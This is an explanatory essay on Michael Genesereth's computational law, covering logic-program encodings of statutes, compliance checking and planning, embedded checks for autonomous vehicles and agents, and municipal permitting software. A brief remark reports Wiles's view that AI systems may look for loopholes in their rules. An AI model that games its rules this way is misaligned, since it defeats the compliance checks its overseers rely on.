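# Michael Genesereth on machine-readable law for autonomous systems and AI agents

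## Computational law and how a machine checks a rule

Computational law is the automation of legal reasoning by computer. Someone writes a legal rule in a formal language, a person or a database supplies the facts of a case, and software works out the legal consequences, such as that a tax is due or that a planned action is illegal. Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist at Stanford University, has argued in work from 2005 onwards that a good deal of law can take this form, and that people could then learn whether an action complies before they take it. In most of his examples, a person needs the answer, but he names self-driving cars and robots among the developments that have made the idea practical. Other writers have since applied it to AI agents, which are AI systems that act towards a goal with little human direction.

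Genesereth came to law from logic. His Stanford Law School faculty profile, *Michael Genesereth*, lists a physics degree from MIT and a doctorate in applied mathematics from Harvard. It also lists him as director of Stanford's Logic Group and research director of CodeX, the university's centre for legal informatics, which he co-founded. CodeX's *Courses* lists him as an instructor in legal informatics from 2014 and in a course named Computational Law as recently as spring 2025.

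### The problem and the definition

Law exists to guide conduct, but it can guide only people who know what it requires. *Computational Law* (2016), the text of a talk Genesereth gave to journalists in May 2015, describes a business traveller in an unfamiliar state who cannot find a speed limit sign. The traveller also does not know whether it is legal there to turn right on red, make a U-turn, or post a bottle of wine to an aunt in Virginia. The answers are in the law, but finding them takes a lot of work or a paid expert.

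He blames the size and complexity of regulation. Rules grow long because people who agree on a general principle still disagree about particular cases, so regulators write the cases in. He likes to compare the 26,911 words of regulation on the sale of cabbages with the 1,322 words in the Declaration of Independence. He took the cabbage figure from the *National Review*, and in a later keynote address, *The Legacy of Hammurabi* (Genesereth, 2021), he gives it only as a reputed number, so it carries little weight. His own insurance policy is a better example. Page 32 covers water damage, but page 112 withdraws that cover, under various conditions, if flood water caused the damage.

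Genesereth thinks the law's detail is useful, because without it everyone would live under one-size-fits-all rules, so he does not conclude that law should be shorter. He attributes the harm of complexity to people's inability to follow the detail, and he thinks computational tools would remove that harm while keeping the benefit.

Genesereth's short CodeX post *What is Computational Law?* (March 2021) defines the field, which it also calls "Complaw", as the branch of legal informatics "concerned with the automation of legal reasoning". Such a system differs from other legal software in that it can apply rules to a real or hypothetical case without further help from a legal expert, a difference Genesereth sums up in the slogan "Answers, not documents!" Intuit's tax-return software, TurboTax, qualifies because it takes the user's figures, computes the tax owed, fills in the forms and, on request,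 cites the relevant parts of the tax code. Westlaw and LexisNexis, the databases in which lawyers search for statutes and cases, do not qualify because a person must still read the documents they return and work out how they apply.

A machine-readable rule is a legal rule written in a formal language that a computer can apply to facts. Putting a statute online does not make it machine-readable in this sense, because the computer only stores the text. The rules can also come from outside government, as with contract terms or company travel policies. Stanford students, for example, choose their courses with a worksheet that shows each degree requirement in red until they have met it, checks prerequisites and blocks combinations that the department does not allow.

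### From the British Nationality Act to online transactions

Genesereth dates the idea to the 1970s at the latest. Its best-known early demonstration came from Imperial College London. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) described turning most of the 1981 statute that defines British citizenship into a logic program, meaning a set of facts and if-then rules from which a general-purpose interpreter derives conclusions. They worked from the top down, starting with the conclusion that somebody is a citizen and replacing each defined concept with its conditions until they reached facts that a user could report, such as a date and place of birth.

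Under the Act's first clause, a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a citizen or has settled in the country. The team translated this into a rule with one conclusion (x is a citizen) and four conditions: x was born in the UK, x's birth date is y, y falls on or after the day the Act took effect, and x has a parent who qualifies on date y. Other rules define when a parent qualifies. The team soon had to rewrite this first version because a later subsection applies only to people who did not become citizens under the earlier ones, so the conclusion had to record both the date and the section under which a person acquired citizenship. The team did much of the work by this kind of trial and error.

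Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983 without expert legal help. The team estimated that the complete Act would take about 500 rules. By December 1983 about 150 of them, covering the acquisition of citizenship, ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

Sergot and his colleagues meant this as an experiment. They chose the Act partly because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law yet in 1983, and they stressed that they had not tried to simulate legal reasoning in general. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)*, an assessment from a European research project on computational law, adds that the program relies on its users to interpret vague terms whose meaning only courts and tribunals can settle. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a definitional statute can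 run as a program, but much weaker evidence about law that depends on precedent.

The paper was still influential. *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming* (Tiscornia, 1995) noted a series of later projects, most of them European. CodeX (2021) announced that its first annual prize for computational law went to three of the paper's authors, Robert Kowalski, Fariba Sadri and Marek Sergot. Genesereth's own work was also connected to the field early on. Sergot and colleagues mention a program by Anne Gardner on offer and acceptance in contract law, which she had built with MRS, a reasoning system that Genesereth and others at Stanford had documented in 1980.

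*Computational Law* (Love and Genesereth, 2005) applied the approach to commerce on the web. The Imperial College program had to ask its user for nearly every fact about a case, but online transactions were starting to generate structured data. Love and Genesereth argued that if rules referred explicitly to such data, automated reasoning could show people how the law affects what they are doing. Once the facts are already in the machine, a check can run while somebody is acting, and Genesereth later called the result embedded law.

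### Checking an office plan

Genesereth explains the mechanics with a small company and one of its internal rules, and he says that government regulations work analogously. He writes the example in simplified English. In the more mathematical notation that a practitioner would use, the facts that matter are these:

```
manages(John, Ken)     office(John, 22)
manages(John, Kat)     office(Ken, 22)
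manages(Jill, Mary)    office(Jill, 24)
manages(Jill, Mike)    office(Kat, 24)
```

(Genesereth's printed list has "Mark" where his prose has "Mary". A human reader passes over the slip, but an interpreter would treat Mark as another employee.)

Two rules go with the facts. The capital letters are variables, which can stand for any person or room:

```
officemate(X, Y)  if  office(X, Z) and office(Y, Z) and X ≠ Y
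illegal           if  manages(X, Y) and officemate(X, Y)
```

The first rule defines a new concept, "officemate", in terms of an old one. Two different people are officemates if they have the same office. The second rule defines "illegal" to encode the company's regulation that no manager may share an office with a direct subordinate. The interpreter handles this definition exactly as it handles the definition of "officemate", and it needs no special knowledge of law or offices.

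What it does need is a way to match facts to conditions, and two steps of inference. From P and from Q, it may conclude "P and Q". From "if R, then S" and from R, it may conclude S. For the office plan the derivation runs as follows:

1. John is in office 22 and Ken is in office 22, both from the list of facts.
2. John and Ken are different people, so the first rule applies with X as John, Y as Ken and Z as 22. John is an officemate of Ken.
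3. John manages Ken, again from the list. The second rule now applies, and the arrangement is illegal.

The same steps show that Jill and Kat are officemates in room 24, but Jill does not manage Kat, so no violation follows. Compliance checking means deriving from given facts and rules whether a situation or action is illegal.

Finding no violation means only that "illegal" does not follow from the listed facts and rules. In Genesereth's prose, Mike shares room 24 with Jill, his manager, which would be a second violation. But the list does not give Mike an office, so an interpreter working from it would miss that violation.

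Logic programs usually treat whatever they cannot derive as false, a convention called negation as failure. Sergot and colleagues found it adequate for most exceptions in the Nationality Act, where an exception could be assumed not to cover a person unless someone showed that it did. It failed for abandoned babies. Under the Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The team's first version made the baby a citizen if the program could not establish that the baby lacked a qualifying parent. But when both parents are unknown, the program cannot derive that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it infers that the baby has none and withholds citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act intends. The team then required positive information about both parents before the program could conclude that the baby had no qualifying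 parent, but called this fix "not entirely satisfactory".

Genesereth acknowledges these problems, including default clauses and provisions that refer to other provisions. He says that well-understood extensions of the language have largely dealt with them since 1986, though he does not work through an example in the essay. For an automated check before an action, it seems that somebody has to decide, for each rule, what the program should conclude when a fact is missing.

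### Planning, conflicts and explanations

Legal planning is more useful than detecting violations. It searches for an action or arrangement that reaches a goal without breaking the rules. Genesereth describes it as compliance checking run backwards: the program starts from the requirement that "illegal" must not follow, then looks for office assignments that satisfy it.

The remedy printed in his essay repeats the original plan. John and Ken still share office 22, so a second check would reject the plan for the same reason. Moving Ken to office 24 fixes the problem, because he then shares with Kat, his peer, and Jill, who manages neither Ken nor Kat.

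The example is small enough to list every plan. There are sixteen ways to place John, Jill, Ken and Kat in two offices. Under the rule, Ken and Kat must be in the office John is not in, while Jill can be in either, so four plans are legal. Only one of these can be reached from the original plan with a single move, which is to move Ken. Moving John to room 24 instead would put him with Kat, whom he also manages. Real problems have too many possible plans to list, and Genesereth notes that planning is harder than checking because a planning program has to consider many hypothetical situations, while a check considers only one.

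Sometimes the search must fail because the rules contradict each other. Genesereth imagines a company with three requirements: every project has a manager and subordinates, no manager may share an office with a subordinate, and everyone on the Skunkworks project must work in one common room. The third requirement makes the Skunkworks manager and subordinates officemates, which the second forbids. This is true whoever they are and whichever room they use, so no seating plan can comply, and a program can prove this before anyone has been hired. The program does need some premises that a human reader supplies without thinking, including that Skunkworks is a project, that its manager counts as one of its personnel, and that a common room counts as an office. The proof does not determine which rule should change, so whoever wrote the rules must decide.

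Drafters could use this on a rule before it takes effect. Home Office officials who had worked on the Nationality Act said much the same when they saw the Imperial College program in January 1984. The Imperial College researchers had already found a gap in the Act themselves, more through the discipline of writing its rules as logic than through any automatic search. If an abandoned baby becomes a citizen because its parents are unknown, and somebody later identifies the parents and neither qualifies, the basis for the baby's citizenship no longer holds, and the Act has no provision for that case.

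This method can explain its conclusions with almost no extra work, because the interpreter has to build a derivation tree to reach them. The conclusion is at the top of the tree, and the rules and facts that support it branch out below. In the office case, "illegal" is at the top. Below it are "John manages Ken", which is a given fact, and "John is an officemate of Ken", which follows from the two office assignments and from John and Ken being different people. A program can show this tree one level at a time, as far down as the user wants.

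The Imperial College system already did so in 1983. In one sample session, a user asks whether a boy named Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The system prompts for his date and place of birth, then his father's name. The user can type "why" to see the chain of rules that makes the father relevant. After more questions about the father, William, the system confirms that Peter is a citizen under section 1.1. If the user types "how", it displays the rule it used and the four conditions it established. The user can ask "how" again about any of these.

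Genesereth's more recent example is Portico, a prototype that Symbium, a company he co-founded, built for architects and homeowners. When Portico rejects a building plan, it can cite the building's actual shadow line and the allowable one and explain how it arrived at each, so an applicant who disagrees can see which figure to dispute.

### Why logic programs

In *The Legacy of Hammurabi*, Genesereth compares logic programming with two other ways to build computational law systems. One is ordinary code in a language such as C or Java. He grants that it runs efficiently, that plenty of programmers can write it and that the industry knows how to manage such projects. But he objects that an ordinary program consists of instructions for one task, so planning needs a different program from checking, and explanations need still more code. Such a program also mixes the legal rule with variable declarations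 and other housekeeping, which makes it hard to verify.

The office example supports Genesereth's point about reuse, since the same definition and prohibition served for checking, planning, detecting a conflict and explaining. The case for easy maintenance is weaker. Sergot and colleagues listed ease of modification among the advantages of writing rules in logic, but they also reported that once they had hundreds of rules, even a minor change could force a major restructuring, and that whether it did was "largely a matter of luck". The interpreters are also imperfect. Prolog, the logic programming language Sergot's team used, gains speed by restricting the logic it can handle, and it sometimes enters an infinite loop and misses a conclusion that follows from the rules.

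The other alternative is software that interprets the legal text directly, without anyone encoding it. In 2021, Genesereth thought this was a good idea in principle but impractical. He said language processing was fine for setting a timer but unreliable for anything complex. As evidence, he cited an anecdote from the computer scientist Henry Kautz, who was following Google's translation of the libretto of *The Barber of Seville* when it produced the line "Dunkin Donuts indeed". That was weak evidence even then, and language models have since changed the question. In April 2026, a panel at CodeX's conference, Stanford Law School's *Computational Law as a Blueprint for AI Reasoning* (2026), was to discuss how to combine the flexibility of modern AI with the guarantees of formal logic.

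He also objected that natural language is ambiguous, whatever the state of the technology. "There is a girl in the room with a telescope" leaves open whether the girl or the room has the telescope, and only context can settle it. A logical formula has one reading, and an interpreter applies it every time. Genesereth is also interested in controlled forms of English that also have only one reading, such as Kowalski's Logical English. *Logical English for Legal Applications* (Kowalski, Dávila and Calejo, 2021) describes it as "syntactic sugar for logic programs", meaning a more readable way of writing the same facts and rules.

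The objection is sound within limits, but encoding a statute does not remove its ambiguity. Whoever writes the formula has to pick a reading, and the program then applies that reading as if it were the law. Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities in the Nationality Act than they had expected, and could usually tell which reading the drafters intended. With a less clearly drafted statute, the person encoding it would be making legal decisions.

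## How an autonomous system could check its own actions

Embedded law is compliance checking built into the device or software a person uses to act, so that the check happens before the action. In his 2015 talk, Genesereth contrasted it with an application that people open when they already know they have a legal question. He saw more potential in building the check into programs that people use for other purposes, because those programs often hold the necessary data. One of CodeX's first projects, Calc, tried this with building codes. Architects usually submit a plan to the city, wait weeks, learn what is wrong with it and start again. Harry Surden, who directed the project, wanted their design software to check the plan instead. The team never finished the project because it lacked funding.

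Genesereth compares embedded law to a friendly police officer in the back seat of a car, or an equivalent dashboard display, telling the driver along the way what the speed limit is, which streets are one-way, and where they may park or make a U-turn. In *The Cop in the Backseat* (2021), a short post on Stanford Law School's website, he notes that much of the early work on automated legal reasoning dealt with disputes after the fact. The officer instead gives legal information when the person acts, or earlier, while they are still planning. Aviation displays already do this in a limited way by showing pilots restricted areas. Genesereth also imagines a walker in Massachusetts who photographs an orchid. One app identifies the flower, and another warns that picking it is illegal there but legal across the state border.

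All of these examples advise a person, and Genesereth writes very little about machines that act for themselves. He mentions self-driving cars and robots in the abstract of the 2015 talk, but not in the talk itself. In 2021 he conceded that driving "may not be an ideal example", because people may stop driving once cars drive themselves, but he kept it as a simple illustration. He does not suggest that the car itself could use the advice the driver needed, though this seems the natural next step.

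### A checking loop for an agent

In *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law*, a 2017 study of Dutch traffic rules, Henry Prakken described how the task changes when a system acts on its own instead of advising a person. An autonomous system has to judge each action moments before taking it, and often no human can check or override the result. The task is also easier in some ways, because the system has no opponent to argue with and most of its cases are routine.

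Prakken compares three ways to make such a system obey the law. Engineers can verify the design in advance, but this works less well as the surroundings become harder to predict. They can train the system on many examples, but this doesn't guarantee that it will obey the law. Or they can give it explicit rules to reason about while it operates, an approach that Genesereth's method would fit. Prakken thinks engineers need a formal specification of traffic law whichever design they choose, because they have to validate the car's behaviour against the law.

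Neither of Genesereth's texts gives a procedure for an agent, so the one below is a reconstruction from his compliance checking and legal planning:

1. The system turns sensor readings, maps and other data into facts of the kind that the rules mention.
2. It takes a candidate action and predicts the facts that would hold if it went ahead.
3. It tries to derive "illegal" from the predicted facts and the rules.
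4. If "illegal" follows, it rejects the action and looks for another. If not, it acts.
5. It records the facts, the rules and any derivation, so that somebody can inspect them later.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, which is the speed limit, towards a bend where it will have only 25 metres of clear road in view. Dutch law requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see to be clear, a rule that Prakken thought within the reach of the technology even in 2017. In the notation of the office example, with speeds in km/h and distances in metres, the two relevant rules are:

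```
illegal  if  speed(V) and limit(L) and V > L
illegal  if  stopping_distance(S) and clear_distance(D) and S > D
```

The car also needs to predict its stopping distance. A vehicle moving at *v* metres per second that takes *t* seconds to start braking, and then slows by *a* metres per second every second, needs *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. If *t* is 0.5 and *a* is 5, a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, covers 6.9 metres before it starts to brake and 19.3 metres while braking, a total of 26.2 metres. That is more than 25 metres, so "illegal" follows from the second rule even though the car is within the speed limit.

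At 45 km/h the car would need 21.9 metres to stop, and neither rule produces a violation. Legal planning can directly find the highest speed at which the car may take the bend. If the program sets the stopping distance to 25 metres and solves for *v*, it gets about 48.6 km/h.

Prakken would probably object to the veto in step 4. He wants legal rules to guide an autonomous system without fully governing it, because some illegal driving is socially acceptable. One of his examples is a driver who passes a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is coming. A car that strictly followed the loop would stay behind that vehicle until it moved, unless somebody had encoded an exception.

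### When no rule applies

In step 4, the system may do anything that it cannot show to be illegal, including illegal actions that its rules leave out. If the programmers had encoded the speed limit but forgotten the stopping rule, the car would take the bend at 50 km/h and its log would show no violation. A missing fact has the same effect. Without a figure for the clear distance, the program cannot apply the stopping rule, so the car would again take the bend at 50 km/h.

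The alternative is default prohibition, under which the system may act only if it can derive a permission. Gaps in the rules then make the system too cautious instead of too bold. Default prohibition also leaves better records, because an auditor can read the derivation behind each permitted action, whereas default permission shows only that the system searched for a violation and found none.

Some law already has this form. California's Vehicle Code permits the testing of autonomous vehicles on public roads if a properly licensed driver sits in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the manufacturer has $5 million of insurance, among other conditions. In *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy*, Constant, Westermann and colleagues (2024) propose that a car check these conditions before it starts its engine. They cite Genesereth's "cop in the backseat" as an analogy, but applying it to a car's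 own decisions is their idea.

Ordinary traffic rules fit default prohibition badly. Prakken reads a speed limit as a ban on driving faster, not as permission to drive at any speed up to the limit. Dutch traffic law mostly states obligations and uses explicit permissions for the exceptions. For example, drivers must keep right, but cyclists may ride in pairs. A car that needed permission for every manoeuvre would need a long list of permissions that no legislature has written. Whenever the list didn't cover a manoeuvre, the car would have to slow down or stop, which can also be illegal. Prakken recounts how Google capped its self-driving cars at 25 mph in a 35 mph zone for safety. California police stopped one doing 24 mph with a queue of traffic behind it, because state law forbids driving so slowly as to impede other vehicles.

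It seems more practical to require explicit permission only for the few actions that could do serious harm, and to let the system do anything else the rules do not forbid.

### A robot guard dog

Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, tried something close to this with an imaginary robot guard dog called Fluffy. He cites Genesereth's definition of the field but uses a different logic, in which each norm pairs conditions with a conclusion, and obligations, permissions and definitions are separate categories. His program can therefore output a permission, whereas Genesereth's office program derives only "illegal".

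Fluffy's owner buys it under a contract with three terms. The dog must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night, or its manufacturer receives a poor rating. It must stay within 200 metres of the home. It may use its taser. Wiles turned these terms into three rules (leaving out the rating) and ran them on five scenarios:

| Scenario | Stop the person | Stay within 200 m | Use the taser |
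|---|---|---|---|
| Night, person at 80 m | Obligation | Obligation | Permission |
| Night, person at 150 m | No obligation | Obligation | No permission |
| Day, person at 150 m | No obligation | Obligation | No permission |
| Dog 250 m from home | Not run | Violation | Not run |
| Taser conditions met | Not run | Not run | Permission |

All five outputs match what Wiles intended. He argues that the taser rule's default, "everything not permitted is unauthorized", is safer for AI systems that may look for loopholes.

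The tests are limited, however. Wiles presents the dog's camera as the source of its facts, and his code does find a face in a webcam image, but he enters the distances and the time of day by hand. In the first three scenarios, he uses the same number for the person's distance and the dog's distance from home. He also enters the taser condition as true or false, so the program never works out whether using the taser would be justified. The code correctly applies the duty to stop people only at night, but no scenario includes the one case that would test this, a person within 100 metres in daylight.

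Wiles acknowledges that the study leaves some problems unsolved. Each set of facts describes a single moment, but a working robot would have to keep updating the facts and rerunning the rules. The program does not rank duties, so if two conflicted, it would report both and give the dog no way to choose. It also cannot work out what someone must do after breaking a rule. When the dog is 250 metres from home, the program reports a violation but derives no duty to go back.

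The conflict problem looks like a limit of this program more than of the approach. Prakken considers reasoning with conflicting rules and priorities essentially solved, and Dutch traffic law sets many of the priorities. For example, traffic signs override general rules, and a police officer's instructions override both.

Making the system follow the rules is a harder problem. The rules determine what Fluffy should do, but separate control software has to carry out an "obligation to stop". If that software doesn't act on the output, the owner gets an accurate record of the breach, but the rules don't prevent it. Similarly, the veto in step 4 of the checking loop works only if the system cannot act without passing through that step.

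### Junction rules for a simulated car

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) connected the rules to simulated moving vehicles. They encoded rules 170 to 183 of the UK's Highway Code, which cover junctions, in Logical English and translated them into Prolog. They then linked the Prolog rules to NetLogo, a program for simulating many agents at once. They wanted a single set of rules that people could read and autonomous vehicles could apply.

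The simulated world has three roads and two junctions, one with a traffic light and one with stop signs. Cars, ambulances and pedestrians move through it. Some cars have simulated human drivers, who react with delays and may speed. NetLogo itself prevents only physical impossibilities, such as two vehicles in the same place, so with the Prolog rules switched off, the vehicles can still drive, but nothing makes them follow the law.

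When the rules are on, a vehicle stopped at a stop sign checks them to see whether it "can" enter the junction, where "can" means it has permission. This applies default prohibition to a single decision. An exception lets ambulances cross a red light if doing so would not directly cause an accident.

A second check comes after the action. Monitors, which stand in for cameras or police, record the colour of the light and a vehicle's position and speed. If the light is red and the vehicle has not stopped, they log a potential violation. A validator then checks whether the vehicle had permission. In the demonstration, an ordinary car that entered on red committed a punishable violation, while an ambulance that did the same committed a "mitigated" one and incurred no penalty.

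Sartor and colleagues offer these cases as a demonstration and do not measure how reliably the vehicles complied. Their second check can detect a vehicle that ignores the rules, but it cannot detect a mistaken permission in them, because the validator uses the same permission rules as the vehicle. If someone had mistakenly encoded a permission for cars to enter on red, the validator would not report a violation when a car did so.

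### Correct rules and wrong facts

Sartor and colleagues assume that the vehicle's sensor readings are correct. If the car approaching the bend registers 30 metres of clear road when there are only 20, its predicted stopping distance of 26.2 metres passes the check. The car then breaks the law even though the rule and the arithmetic are correct.

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a similar case in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove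 past the bus while the stop arms were still out, which Texas law forbids, though it didn't cause a crash.

Even a perfectly encoded rule against passing a school bus with active signals would have allowed this, because one of its conditions was false in the data. A human supplied the incorrect information, so putting a person in the loop does not remove the problem. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not describe how Waymo's software represents traffic law. The incident is therefore good evidence of the effect of incorrect information, but it does not test machine-readable rules themselves.

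Missing facts can be just as serious. According to a 2014 account cited by Prakken, Google's car detected pedestrians only as moving columns of pixels. It would have avoided hitting a police officer at the roadside but would not have registered the officer's signal to stop. Under Dutch law, the car would have missed the instruction with the highest priority. Police signals were still a problem in November 2026, when Waymo recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles because they could fail to stay stopped for an officer's hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

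Waymo's troubles with freeway construction zones are harder to classify. An earlier recall covered 3,871 cars that might fail to recognise certain closures, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, which sounds like an error about the facts. California banned Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after further incidents. But the state's Department of Motor Vehicles gave reasons that describe what the cars did without explaining why, as reported by Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, so the ban is not evidence that perception failed.

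One response is to give each fact a probability and update it as evidence comes in, as Constant and colleagues do. In their worked example, a car starts with a 30% probability that it is on a public road. A first piece of evidence, such as map data, is four times as likely if the road is public, and raises the probability to 63%. A weaker sensor reading raises it to 68%. The car then accepts the more probable answer as a fact and applies the legal rule to it, so the rest of its reasoning ignores the 32% chance that the answer is wrong. A designer would surely want a car stopped for a school bus to keep waiting even if there were only a small chance that the bus's signals were active. Besides encoding the rule, somebody has to decide how small that chance must be before the risk of passing is acceptable.

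## Who writes, publishes and enforces machine-readable rules

Most of Genesereth's examples start with rules that somebody has already encoded. He has written little about who should encode them, and most of what he says about lawmakers concerns the quality of the rules.

In his 2015 talk, Genesereth called it "conceivable" that regulators would write more categorical rules as the technology became established, though he did not recommend it. A categorical rule, such as a numerical speed limit, has conditions that leave little room for judgment, so software could apply more of the law if more rules were categorical. Writing such rules would go further than translating existing law, because regulators would be changing the rules partly to suit the software.

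He also wants better tools for the people who draft rules. In his 2021 keynote, Genesereth proposed an editor for law, similar to those programmers use to test and debug code, that would supply ready-made definitions and sample laws and help authors find faults in a draft. In a shorter post that year, he added that technology should help regulators analyse proposed rules for cost, overlap and inconsistency. In the longer term, he imagines software that recommends rules covering more cases from the outset, so that fewer disputes reach the courts. He concedes that logic alone could not do this, because the software would need information about what people want and a policy for balancing different people's interests.

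Some drafters already have simpler tools. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office, in *Computer-Readable Legislation Project* (2026), lists a "logic visualiser" among its main results.

Genesereth presents computational law as "the natural next step" in how governments publish law. Around 1750 BC, the Babylonian king Hammurabi had his laws carved in stone so that people could know what he expected of them and what would happen if they disobeyed. Genesereth notes that other codes were older, and that one of them, the code of Ur-Nammu, already used explicit if-then rules. Since Hammurabi, governments have published law by distributing its text, first on tablets, then in books and now online. Genesereth argues that this no longer works when the rules are too long and difficult for people to follow. In the 2015 talk he connected this to the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. Due process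 includes notice, which means that people must be able to learn of a rule before the state charges them with breaking it. Some legal scholars argue that an incomprehensible law does not give notice.

In Genesereth's examples, companies and universities encode the law. The comparison with Hammurabi, a ruler who published his own law, seems to imply that governments should publish the machine-readable version too, but Genesereth does not ask them to in either the 2015 talk or the 2021 keynote. Other people have called for official versions.

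### Three ways to divide the work

In July 2026, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, proposed that the state authorise one executable version of the law in force and share it as public infrastructure. *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) calls this approach "Law as Code". The code would flag the points that call for discretion instead of turning them into fixed rules. Every digital system that applies a law needs a translation of it, and public authorities and software vendors now make these translations separately, over and over. The results are inconsistent and leave governments dependent on particular vendors.

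Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026) propose a more gradual version in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, a white paper for the Computing Research Association. They want agencies to start with the regulations that matter most, and they want each agency to maintain its own rules under shared standards. They note that few public collections of executable rules exist today. Vinay Chaudhri wrote a textbook on logic programming with Genesereth.

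The alternatives are to let a private firm encode the law for its customers, or to let each developer encode it for their own product. The three arrangements compare roughly as follows:

| Who encodes | Who answers for errors | Who updates the code | If text and code conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator | The regulator, though its legal liability would depend on legislation | The agency responsible for the rule | The text prevails |
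| A private firm | The government for its official decisions, and the firm as far as its contract provides | The firm | The text prevails, but users may not notice the conflict |
| Each developer | The developer or whoever uses the system, depending on liability law | Every developer separately | The text prevails, but each product may depart from it differently |

If the text of the law prevails over official code, someone who follows a mistake in that code has still broken the law. A government that publishes such code would have to decide whether that person has a defence.

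When a private company turns law into code, its software's interpretation can prevail in practice even though the legal text has the final authority. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports Harry Surden, who had directed the Calc project at CodeX, as saying that TurboTax contains many judgments about tax law that the US tax authority accepts more or less without question. Vendors can also use contracts to pass responsibility to their customers. CivicPlus, which sells software for reviewing building plans, forbids customers to present the results as official decisions and requires qualified staff to verify every result. If the staff miss a mistake, the city will probably be held responsible.

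### Symbium

Symbium, the San Francisco company behind Portico, is the best practical test of Genesereth's ideas so far, and he has a stake in it. The company lists him, Leila Banijamali and Abhijeet Mohapatra as co-founders. It uses logic programming to check home building projects, and it has trademarked "Complaw", Genesereth's short name for the field, as the name of its technology.

City of Pinole's *Instant Permitting for Residential Energy Projects* explains the permit process in one Californian city. A homeowner or contractor enters an address and answers questions about the project. Symbium checks the answers against state and local rules, shows whether the project complies, and explains any problem and how to correct it. If the project qualifies, the applicant uploads a declaration, pays the fees and receives a permit immediately. The service covers jobs such as re-roofing, car chargers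 and solar systems of up to 38.4 kilowatts.

This is an example of default prohibition, since nobody gets an instant permit unless the program finds that the project qualifies. A project that does not qualify can still go through the city's ordinary application system, so a gap in the encoded rules delays the project but does not block it. The program relies on applicants' answers, but the city still inspects the work and may catch a false one.

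According to Government Technology's *Symbium Opens Service for Analyzing Zoning, Building Codes*, Symbium first encoded the planning codes of eight Californian local governments, including Los Angeles and San Francisco, for people who wanted to build a second, smaller home on their land. Users could place a model of the building on a map of the property, and the model turned red, with an explanation, wherever the code forbade it. Banijamali said the system had also found contradictions in one city's planning code that its staff didn't know about. A subscription version let cities see how a rule change would affect what people could build. Finding contradictions and testing rule changes are among the uses Genesereth had in mind for drafting tools, though the evidence for both comes from the company. Banijamali left rules that call for design judgment to human planners.

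Symbium now concentrates on permits. Its customers include Bakersfield, Ventura, San Mateo County and Irvine, and Culver City announced in *Now Available* (2026) that it had joined them. Demand is partly due to SB 379, a 2022 state law that calls on cities and counties to issue home solar permits automatically, according to the City of Irvine. Symbium claims in *The Modern Permitting Platform* that it serves more than 100 jurisdictions and has saved 3.5 million project hours.

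The best outside account of the platform's results is *AI is shaking up local permitting processes*, by the freelance journalist John Lorinc. Bakersfield tried the platform in early 2025 and opened it fully that July. Phil Burns, the city's development services director, told Lorinc that staff had been spending 30 minutes to an hour on each review and that applicants had waited a day or two. He said the review is now instantaneous and "there's no human error". In its own case study, however, Symbium dates the Bakersfield service to 2023 and claims that reviews are 75% faster, taking hours instead of days.

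Simple permits seem to have become much faster in Bakersfield. It is unclear whether they are also more accurate, because neither account gives an error rate for Symbium. The only accuracy figure in Lorinc is a guess by Michael Lane, of the urban policy group SPUR, that AI permitting platforms in general are "probably 80 to 90% accurate". Removing human reviewers also does not fix mistakes in the encoded rules.

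The city is responsible for those mistakes, at least formally. In *Where can I find my permit status*, Symbium tells users that it is "never the issuing authority" and that the city or county keeps the official record. It also says that local governments decide which types of project to allow on the platform. But the company maintains the code. Ripon's five-year licence, which had no direct cost to the city, included automatic updates in response to changes, according to Manteca Bulletin's *Ripon streamlining city's solar permitting system*. A city that neither writes the rules nor reviews each permit may struggle to notice when the company has misread its law.

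### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

If every developer encodes the law separately, their versions may differ even when the rule looks simple. Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, Lisa Shay and John Nelson tested this with speed limits. Speeding should be an easy case because it is a strict liability offence, which means a driver can be guilty without knowing or intending it, according to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. A program therefore needs only the car's speed and the limit.

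The researchers gave 52 programmers the same driving data, with exact figures for the car's speed and the speed limit. Each wrote a program to count the violations and issue tickets. Robohub reports that the number of tickets varied between programs because the programmers had to interpret the law. They had to choose between the letter of the law, which makes every excess a violation, and its intent, which might tolerate small ones. They also had to decide what counts as one offence. A police officer with a speed gun takes a single reading, but a computer can take readings continuously. In Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers ask whether each reading above the limit should be a separate offence, or each unbroken run of them.

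These choices can greatly change the number of tickets issued. Suppose a car travels 2 mph over the limit for ten minutes while a computer records its speed every second. A program that tolerates small excesses issues no tickets, a program that treats the whole stretch as a single offence issues one ticket, and a program that treats every reading as an offence issues 600.

The researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exemption for herself. The researchers warned governments against outsourcing such coding, because someone with the authority to make rules needs to decide details that seem minor. They also recommended a standards body and code that the public can inspect.

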